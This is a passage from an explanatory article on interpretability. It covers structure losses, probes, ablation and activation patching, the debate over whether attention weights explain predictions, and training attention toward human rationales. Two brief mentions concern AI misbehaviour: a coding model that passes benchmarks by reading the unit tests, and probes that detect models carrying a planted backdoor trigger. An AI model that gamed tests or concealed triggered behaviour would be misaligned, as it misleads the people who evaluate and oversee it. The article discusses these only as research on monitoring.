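# Training neural networks toward a chosen internal structure, and whether the computation follows

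## What it means to train a model's internals, and how use is tested

A neural network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. The outputs are labels for an image classifier and predictions of the next token, a word or a piece of one, for a language model. This standard loss is called the task loss, and it depends only on the outputs. Training determines how the network computes them, and people usually find that computation hard to follow.

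Some designers therefore add a second term, a structure loss, which is small when the network's internals match a structure chosen in advance, called the imposed structure. This might be attention that falls on the words a human would underline, a layer whose units stand for named concepts, a wiring with few connections, or a set of modules with separate functions. The network may then compute its answers through the imposed structure, or it may keep the structure loss small while computing them elsewhere in the network.

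Researchers add the extra term because a task loss rarely has a single solution. Many settings of the weights reach the same task loss while relying on different concepts, a problem that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call underspecification in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. For example, a coding model that solves a benchmark problem and one that passes by reading the unit tests may earn the same reward. A structure loss rules out some solutions, but several may remain, and some of them may not use the imposed structure.

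### The parts of a transformer

Many of the experiments on this question use transformers, the architecture behind today's AI assistants. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and from then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the two steps of layer ℓ as

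h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The vector after the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks added, so we can ask what each block contributed. Information already in the stream can also pass any block unchanged. The architecture therefore allows a bypass, meaning any route from input to output that avoids the imposed structure.

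Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on (in a language model, the current and earlier ones), and a softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three positions, the sum is 0.7·v₁ + 0.2·v₂ + 0.1·v₃. A final matrix maps this sum back into the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from several positions and writing to one. Because each weight multiplies a value vector, a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing to the sum. In later layers, the value at a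 position may also contain information that earlier heads moved there from other words.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts rather than just one, which makes them harder to interpret.

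Layer normalization rescales the vector between these blocks. Diagrams often omit it, but it matters when training a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a special activation function reduced unwanted signals to low values, and a later normalization step amplified them again.

### A loss term for the inside

The general objective is

L = L_task + λ·L_structure

where λ sets how much task performance the designer will give up for a better match to the chosen shape. Fel and colleagues present the same formula as a softened constraint, that is, minimize the task loss while keeping the violation below some tolerance, and they point out that a finite λ need not enforce the constraint exactly. The structure term can act on almost anything measurable in the network:

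- **Attention weights.** The term can penalize each link between positions, or the distance between the model's attention and a rationale, the words or image regions that a human annotator marked as the reason for a label.
- **Activations.** The term can tie a unit to a labelled concept, limit how many units are active, or ask that a simple classifier be able to recover some quantity. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a term of this last kind raised a classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.77–0.79 to 0.95–0.98, at a cost of about 0.01 nats of loss.
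- **Weights.** Most can be pushed to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this with a hard rule instead of a penalty: after every training step only the largest weights survive.
- **Modules and routing.** The term can reward the network for sending each type of input to the part reserved for it.
- **Influence.** Fel and colleagues penalize the square of a score for how strongly the output responds to a chosen concept.
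- **Interventions.** In interchange intervention training, which *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) summarizes, a researcher supplies a causal model of the task, and training pushes the network to react to swapped activations as that causal model predicts.

Loss terms on attention, activations, weights or routing reward a network for having a particular internal structure. Only loss terms on influence and interventions depend on how the output changes when the internals change.

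### Visible, decodable, used

People who report that a network "has" some structure may be making any of three claims. One is that the structure is visible, meaning that the expected pattern appears when you plot the attention weights or list the active units. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), traces how researchers came to separate plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. A visible pattern is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

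A stronger claim is that the information is decodable. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model (often a single linear layer) trained to predict some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the property, or at least something that correlates with it. A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by memorizing, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy.

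The third claim is causal use, meaning that changing the component changes the output in the expected way. Probe accuracy is poor evidence for this claim. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes for properties such as tense scored about the same whether or not the model's training task required the property.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between probe accuracy and causal effect within one network. They trained a vision transformer, which treats an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes, and it reached perfect accuracy. They copied activations between runs on images with different counts. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that held objects. Yet copying the activation of one such patch from a two-object run into a one-object run switched the answer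 from 1 to 2, even though the same object was present in both images. In the final layers, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on these patches, but copying their activations did not change the answer. This is a toy task, but the pattern held over 20 image pairs.

A language model's internal activations can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate and trained a probe on its final-layer residual stream. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

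### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

To test use, one has to interfere. An ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative about the current input and records what happens to the output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the common versions by the replacement value:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
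- Resample ablation sets it to the value it took on another input, drawn at random.

The choice of ablation matters because an activation has a constant part, its average, and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A component that supplies the same useful constant on every input would look important under zero ablation but unused under mean ablation. Li and Janson measure the damage by the ablation loss gap, which is the ablated model's average loss measured against the full model's predictions.

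An interchange intervention is more selective because the experimenter chooses the input that supplies the replacement activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing some activations with those from a run on "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so if the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the swapped activations carry the landmark's identity, and the model uses it.

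A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. A component is sufficient but not necessary when either it or another component could do the job alone, and necessary but not sufficient when the job takes both. Researchers test for both properties in a circuit, a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that small circuits in its sparse models could do their tasks with the rest of the network pruned away, and that ablating just those circuits severely impaired performance. According to Barez and colleagues, however, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80%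 of the variance in behaviour.

### Two channels, one answer

A model with only two internal numbers can satisfy a structure loss without using the supervised number to compute its output. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is x. The structure loss trains the supervised channel, s, to equal x. The free channel, r, is unsupervised but also happens to equal x. The output is a·s + b·r.

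Since s and r both equal x, the output is (a + b)·x, and the average squared error is (1 − a − b)². Every choice with a + b = 1 makes this task loss zero. The structure loss, the average of (s − x)², does not contain a or b at all, and it is zero throughout. Three solutions on that line look identical until someone intervenes:

| | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
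| Task loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structure loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe for x on s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared error with s set to its mean, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared error with r set to its mean, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Squared error with s resampled | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output for x = +1 with s taken from x = −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Setting s to its mean leaves an output of b·x, which differs from the target by a·x, so the squared error is a². Ablating r instead tests whether s is sufficient, and the squared error is b². A resampled s has the right sign half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so the average squared error is 2a², twice that of mean ablation. The extra error arises because the replacement inserts false information, which is one of several ways ablation can mislead.

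A larger λ would not help, because the structure loss it multiplies is already zero. Incidental details such as the starting weights, weight decay and the scale of r determine which solution training reaches. The task loss has the same gradient with respect to a as to b, so gradient descent changes both by equal amounts and preserves their initial difference. From a₀ and b₀, it ends at a = (1 + a₀ − b₀)/2. A small penalty on a² + b², as in ordinary weight decay, moves the solution to a = b = 0.5, or very near it. A penalty on |a| + |b| would be the same for all three solutions. If r carried 3x instead of x, training from a = b = 0 would end at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, with nine tenths of the output coming through the unsupervised channel. The structure loss would still be zero, so it does not show how much the output depends on each channel.

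### Used, shared or bypassed

The table's columns show the possible outcomes of structural training. The model may use the imposed structure, rely partly on it and partly on other routes, or bypass it. Real networks can fall anywhere between full use and full bypass, and the same network can vary from one input to another.

Designers sometimes leave a bypass open on purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that expresses its hidden state as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual for the remainder. With the residual included, the sum equals the hidden state exactly, so anything the concepts miss still gets through. Removing the residual forces everything through the concepts, but the developers kept it after finding that, without it, the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, levelled off around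 0.31 instead of 0.36 and validation loss was worse from the start.

How much a bypass matters depends on what the designer wanted the structure for. The most common aim is readability, so that someone can look at s and learn why the model answered as it did. Another is robustness, the hope that a model which reasons through the right concepts will keep working when conditions change. In Fel and colleagues' example, a bird classifier should give the same label when only the background is different. Suppose the free channel breaks after training and r becomes −x, so the output is (a − b)·x. The model with a = 1 is still right every time, but the model with a = 0 is now wrong every time. The second model fails at both aims, and the failure is harder to notice because its supervised channel still shows the correct value.

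For some kinds of monitoring, decodable information is enough. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour, in which linear probes identified triggered runs with an AUC above 0.99. The output of such a probe has to correlate with the bad behaviour, but the probe can read information that the model never uses.

Editing is the aim that depends most on the model using the trained component, since changing an unused component does nothing. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, built what amounts to a full-scale version of the case in the a = 0 column. The model, a transformer of about 126 million parameters, contained a library of 600 slots for causal knowledge, divided by type of evidence. An auxiliary loss with λ = 0.1 encouraged it to route each type of evidence to the matching slots.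 The library was the only causal state that an editor could write to, and the rest of the network took in representations that passed through it, so training could have made the answers depend on the slots' contents. The model learned to route evidence by type, far more than unsupervised controls did, and its language-modelling loss stayed within 0.0082 nats of a comparable model without the library. Xun then edited the causal structure in the slots, for instance by reversing the sign of a cause. All 150 edits took effect in the library, but none moved the model's answer by more than 0.0002.

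## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

Attention weights are an obvious part of a network to inspect, because you can colour each word in a sentence by its weight. A designer can also include them directly in a structure loss. But researchers disputed in 2019 whether a large weight on a word means that the model uses the word. If it doesn't, training with such a loss can change the weight without changing how much the model relies on the word.

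### Shuffling, replacing and removing weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied an older design than the transformer. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven binary classification datasets, including film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

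Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in the word, here with the attention held fixed. Another is leave-one-out, the change in output when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. With a simpler encoder that processes each word by itself, the range was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not a gold standard, but on nearly all the datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

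If attention weights show what a model uses, different weights should also give different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many cases where the prediction barely changed, even though one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for the most different weights that kept a classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. For one negative film review, the trained weights fell on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the model's score was the same. They found very different alternatives for a large share of texts. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few telltale words determined the prediction for discharge summaries that did indicate diabetes, and moving attention off those words changed it.

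Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier chose a different label. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, so the weights did carry some information. But in models that attended over the sentences of a document, 84–90% of test documents kept their label in both cases.

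Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the label flipped. If attention ranks items by importance, removing those with the largest weights first should flip the label quickly. Removing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually flipped it sooner. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order was quicker on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order was. In recurrent models that attended over hundreds of words, they often had to remove many items with tiny weights before the label flipped. When they removed the encoder, so that each vector depended on only one word, labels flipped much sooner and the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better. Both papers therefore suggest that the encoder underneath the attention layer is a large part of the problem.

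### The reply, and what counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention layer from the network and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced those weights. The search had so much freedom that its success is unsurprising. An average review in their IMDb film dataset has 179 words, and the model only has to combine 179 weighted vectors into one score.

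Their own version trained a whole second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each example, the loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ and α are the predictions and attention weights, a is the new model and b the original. TVD (total variation distance) is half the summed absolute difference between the two predictions, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the two sets of weights move apart. This is a task loss plus a structure loss, except that the structure is "anything unlike the original attention".

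Wiegreffe and Pinter report the distance between weights as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69. On IMDb, the new model reached an average distance of 0.615 with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar distance. So a trained model's attention can change greatly without lowering F1 on some tasks, though less freely than the search over single texts had suggested.

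"Attention is not not Explanation" also reports some simpler checks. One set all the attention weights equal, which lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. The paper dropped both datasets from its argument because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another check retrained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on short film-review sentences but a lot on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, so the strange alternative weights found there are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

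The most interesting check used the weights to guide a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that processes each word without its context and forced it to combine the words using weights taken from elsewhere:

| F1 of the small network, by source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
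| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights guided the small network best on three of the four datasets and practically tied on the other, so they do pick out words that matter for the task. This doesn't show that the LSTM model depended on them. The IMDb model in the last row scored 0.905 with its own odd weights, but the same weights lowered the small network's score to 0.700. Presumably the IMDb model's LSTM had carried the evidence to whichever positions received attention.

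Whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a prediction can have several, and human judges should decide how good each one is. Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that under this stricter definition, finding very different weights for the same prediction counts against attention. The stricter definition is the relevant one for a structure loss meant to control what the model uses.

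Alternative attention weights are harder to find on some tasks than on others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the trained-adversary method on question answering and inference, and the method failed to produce different attention. Most of the striking results come from classifiers that need only one bit from a long text.

### Why a weight and its effect come apart

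Transformers also have the encoder problem, because each layer acts as an encoder for the next. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. A word's contribution to the representation at its own position fell steadily with depth, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. A heatmap that assigns an upper-layer weight to the word originally at that position is therefore partly wrong. A model can also lose access to a word at one position and still get its content from a neighbouring one.

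*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tested a remedy for recurrent classifiers, an extra training term that ties each position's vector to the word at that position. On film-review sentences, shuffling the attention lowered F1 by 5.0 points in an ordinary model and by 18.0 points in one trained with the extra term. Accuracy with the attention intact hardly changed (84.2 against 83.5). So training can make attention matter more, but here it did so by constraining the vectors being averaged, while leaving the attention weights free.

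Even with the vectors fixed, more than one set of weights may produce the same output. Take a head whose value vectors are single numbers, and three positions with values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which give the middle position no weight. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for a text of n tokens and value vectors of d dimensions, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions while staying positive, summing to one and leaving the head's output the same. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. The proof assumes the weights can be set freely, but the trained queries and keys may be unable to produce most of the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same objection to Jain and Wallace.

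A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the size of its vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) rewrote the output as a sum of terms α·f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's final matrix, and measured the length of each term. In BERT, the separator token between passages gets a very large share of the attention but contributes little, because its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). This fits an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes this behavior as an approximate "no-op".

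Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not lower attention weights. Word rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight. Attention weights can also understate a token's contribution. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with little attention in GPT-2, an early language model, can have very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

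Finally, later layers may not use a head's output. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports an example in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Some of its 324 heads attend in patterns that resemble known regulation between genes. Switching off the heads that matched best did not harm the model's predictions of what happens when a gene is disturbed. Ablating MLP blocks had no measurable effect either, so the network probably spreads this computation over many redundant parts.

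### Routing between layers

Newer architectures have more attention weights to inspect. Attention residuals, a design from 2026, replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of the outputs of earlier stages, using a softmax to set the weights. These weights appear to show which earlier stages each stage draws on.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested this on the block version, which groups layers to save memory. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers in eight blocks. Its task was to find the value listed next to a given name in a short prompt and pick it from four candidates, which it did 54% of the time. Javadov set the routing weights of one kind of source to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The routing into attention blocks and into MLP blocks gave separate results:

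| Source | Share of routing into attention | Cost of removal | Share of routing into MLP | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token embedding | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

In both cases, a source with a smaller share mattered more than the one with the largest share. The MLP blocks drew 60% of their input from the current block and 23% from the token embedding, but removing the token embedding hurt performance five times as much as removing the current block. Almost all of that harm arose in the first third of the layers, which an average over all layers hides. The most recent finished block received 8–10% of the routing, and removing it did almost no harm.

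As a control, Javadov also loaded an ordinary transformer, trained without any routing, into the same software, which assigns it routing weights by a fixed formula. These weights averaged 0.840 on the current block, exactly as the formula predicts, and did not depend on the input. Someone who looked only at the plots could have mistaken them for a finding about the model. The evidence comes from one trained network on one simple task, and when removing a route does not hurt performance, that may only mean that other routes substitute for it.

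### A prime that mattered with almost no attention

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers on a problem from number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. For each prime p, the Frobenius trace aₚ is the difference between p + 1 and the number of solutions modulo p. The models received the first 128 traces, including those at composite positions, which can be computed from those at primes. They distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with about 99% accuracy.

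Mathematicians have a rule of thumb for this, the Mestre-Nagao sum, which adds up the traces with weights proportional to log(p)/p. Konda found that the input weights of the most informative neuron in the second layer's MLP followed the same formula, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

Attention weights were a rougher guide to what the models used. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to composite positions, as the mathematics would suggest. But when Konda copied activations at single positions from a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, the primes ranked differently by effect on the output than by attention weight. In the model he examined most closely, the prime 31 had the largest effect, shifting the output by 3.4% of the gap between the two runs, though a head typical of the pattern gave it a weight below 0.01. The prime 11 had the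 largest weight in that head, 0.101, but an effect below 1%. The prime 13 was a close second on both measures, with a weight of 0.095 and an effect of 3.1%, so the difference in which prime ranked first is weak evidence of a mismatch. The contrast between 11 and 31 is stronger evidence.

This model reads its answer from a single summary position, so information about 31 must have reached that position through attention. It could have come through another head, a small weight on a long value vector, or a third position. Together, the attention heads directly accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the output, and the second-layer MLP contributed most.

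### When one attention link carries the answer

In some networks, the attention pattern does show the mechanism. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. In the second layer, about 98% or more of the attention from a closing position went to that bracket, compared with the 1% to 2% it would have received if attention were spread equally.

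Cutting this one link before the softmax lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014. Copying activations from a clean run into a run with a wrong opening bracket identified the same location. Copying them just after the second layer's attention fully restored the right answer, but copying them just before it did not restore it at all.

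Sharma and colleagues also trained probes for nesting depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. The probes could decode depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value in the base model), but removing its direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. In this case, attention weights were a better guide to causal use than a probe. But when the researchers instead removed directions found by the probes from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Those directions apparently help determine where the head attends, even though the output does not depend on them afterwards.

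This case is favourable because the answer depends on a single earlier token, each layer has one head, and nothing else in the string reveals the bracket type. In a similar experiment on matching verbs to their subjects, cutting one link reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer did part of the lookup, which failed only when both links were cut. A structure loss aimed at one head could miss such a solution.

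### Moving the weights, and learning which ones to trust

A test more directly relevant to training is to move attention toward chosen words and see whether behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this without retraining by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters showed no significant benefit, and in a third model, OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances cancelled gains at short ones. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help several of the models, which suggests that such tokens are useful because of what the network computes at their positions. The models are small, and Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention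 only five tokens back, so the lack of benefit at longer distances is weak evidence that increasing attention doesn't help.

Attention can still predict causal effects if one first learns which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gave each head a coefficient θ and scored a piece of the input by

score = Σ θ(head) · (attention from the generated text to that piece)

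with the sum running over all heads in all layers. They fitted the coefficients by deleting random parts of many inputs and measuring how the probability of the model's response changed. On new inputs, the scores predicted the effects of deletions about as well as methods that run fresh ablations every time, and at a fraction of the cost. A plain average over heads was often quite inaccurate. In one of their examples, a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances in the match report while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of per-head features to predict which regions of an image a reasoning model depends on.

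A designer could use such coefficients to choose which attention heads to supervise. But the coefficients describe a model trained without a loss on its attention weights, and they may not hold once such a loss is added. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that training can reduce a model's attention to chosen tokens while the model still relies on them.

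## Training attention to match human rationales

Pruthi and colleagues lowered attention to chosen words without stopping their models from using those words. Many researchers have tried the reverse, raising attention to the words that a person marked as the reason for a label, in the hope that the model will rely on such words in new texts. The 2019 dispute over attention gives reason to doubt that it will, but that dispute mostly concerned unsupervised attention weights, and a loss applied throughout training might also change the layers underneath.

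### From marked words to a loss

Suppose an annotator labels the sentence "I hate this movie" as negative and marks "hate" as the reason. The rationale is then the mask (0, 1, 0, 0), with a 1 for each marked word. Dividing the mask by the number of marked words turns it into a target that sums to one, as attention weights do. Here only one word is marked, so the mask doesn't change. Applying a softmax to the mask instead spreads the target more evenly, giving "hate" e/(e + 3), or 0.475, and each of the other words 1/(e + 3), or 0.175. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, use this sentence as their example and train with softmax targets.

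The choice of conversion matters more for long texts. The film reviews in one dataset average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. Division gives each marked token a target of 0.030 and each unmarked token zero. The softmax gives each marked token 0.0050 and each unmarked token 0.0018, so the marked tokens together get 16% of the target, compared with 7% under equal attention.

The designer also has to reduce the model's attention to one number per word. A transformer has a weight for every pair of positions in every head and layer. Researchers usually take the weights from a special token at the start of the text to each word, because the classifier uses that token's final vector. They agree less about which heads and layers to supervise. Some supervise every head in every layer, some a share of the heads in each layer, and some only the last layer, averaged over its heads. In 2022, Stacey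 and colleagues got their largest gains in accuracy by supervising just three heads.

Say the averaged weights on the four words are 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25. Four common distances then give these losses:

| Distance | Softmax target | Target (0, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.075 | 0.313 |
| Mean squared error | 0.006 | 0.133 |
| KL divergence, Σ target · ln(target / attention) | 0.047 | 0.981 |
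| Attention mass on unmarked words, divided by the number of words | 0.156 | 0.156 |

Attention mass needs only the mask, so it is the same in both columns. Order loss, another option, penalizes only cases where an unmarked word gets more attention than a marked one, and this sentence has none.

The weight λ is hard to choose because the distances differ so much in size. On the long film reviews, the KL divergence for an untrained BERT was 0.084 and the mean squared error was 0.0000008. A classifier that guesses between two labels has a task loss of about 0.69, so with λ = 1 the squared error would have practically no influence. Herrewijnen and colleagues first multiplied each attention loss by a constant to make it initially equal to the task loss, then searched for λ between 0.1 and 100. The best value still varied a lot. For BERT with absolute error, it was 0.13 with 200 training reviews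 and 25.5 with 500.

### Supervising the top layer

An attribution method scores how much each input token contributed to a prediction. Attention is one such method, but it is poor evidence of whether supervision made the classifier rely on the words humans marked, because the loss directly rewards attention to those words. If the classifier has learned to rely on them, other attribution methods should also give them higher scores.

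Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran this check by training BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer that can read long texts, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The rationales came from an existing heuristic that used sentiment labels on individual phrases. The loss was the mean absolute error between the target, normalized by division, and the start token's top-layer attention, averaged over heads. They set λ = 1 and averaged their results over 15 random seeds.

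They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, which here is the chance, in percent, that a method scores a random marked token above a random unmarked one. A score of 50 means no agreement. Top-layer attention scored 35.6, worse than chance, when trained without the rationale loss and 78.6 when trained with it.

The other methods' AUC hardly changed. DecompX splits each vector into the parts that came from each input token and carries those parts through every component of the network, including the MLP blocks. The AUC of the version that also includes the classifier head went from 58.5 to 58.4. ALTI combines attention weights with value vectors, the residual stream and layer normalization, and aggregates over layers. Its AUC rose from 59.0 to 64.5, perhaps partly because the supervised attention is among its inputs. For most methods, the scores from a supervised model and an unsupervised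 one correlated about as well as the scores from two unsupervised models with different seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that training satisfied the loss at the top layer, while the layers below still did the computation that draws on other words. Their layer-by-layer measurements fit this conclusion, since the AUC changed only at the top layer. Moving the top layer's attention weights onto "hate" does not remove the information from other words that earlier layers have already mixed into the vectors at "hate" and at the start token.

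The supervised models did slightly better on reviews from other sources. F1 rose from 94.4 to 95.1 (out of 100) on Yelp reviews and from 91.0 to 93.1 on a set of long film reviews, but stayed the same on SST-2 itself. Much of the average gain came from having fewer bad runs. Earlier researchers had credited such gains to better use of the marked words, but these models improved with little sign of using those words better.

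### A measure that spans all layers

A loss can also be applied to attention rollout, which tracks attention through the whole network. Rollout replaces each layer's attention matrix A with ½A + ½I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual stream copying each position forward. It then multiplies these matrices together across layers.

A two-layer model reading the start token, "hate" and "movie" is enough to show the difference. In the top layer, the start token puts all its attention on "hate", which matches the rationale perfectly. In the lower layer, both the start token and "hate" put all their attention on "movie". Rollout then assigns 0.25 to the start token, 0.25 to "hate" and 0.5 to "movie", so the unmarked word gets the largest share. Training has to change the lower layer to fix this. If the start token and "hate" both attend to "hate" there too, the share of "hate" rises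 to 0.75 and that of "movie" falls to zero.

The gradients differ for the same reason. Rollout at layer ℓ depends on that layer's attention and on the rollout at layer ℓ − 1, so by the chain rule its gradient includes the gradient of the rollout one layer down, and so on to the first layer. The gradient of a loss on top-layer attention has no such term, and it reaches the lower layers only through their effect on the vectors from which the top layer computes its attention weights.

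Simply adding a rollout loss with λ = 1 achieved almost nothing, and even rollout's own AUC rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The loss itself stayed at 0.064, when training on it alone could bring it down to 0.032. Ferreira and colleagues therefore turned the loss into a constraint:

minimize L_task subject to L_rationale ≤ b

with b close to the lowest value they had been able to reach. They enforced it by adjusting the weight on the rationale loss during training instead of fixing λ in advance. The AUC of each attribution method then looked like this:

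| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
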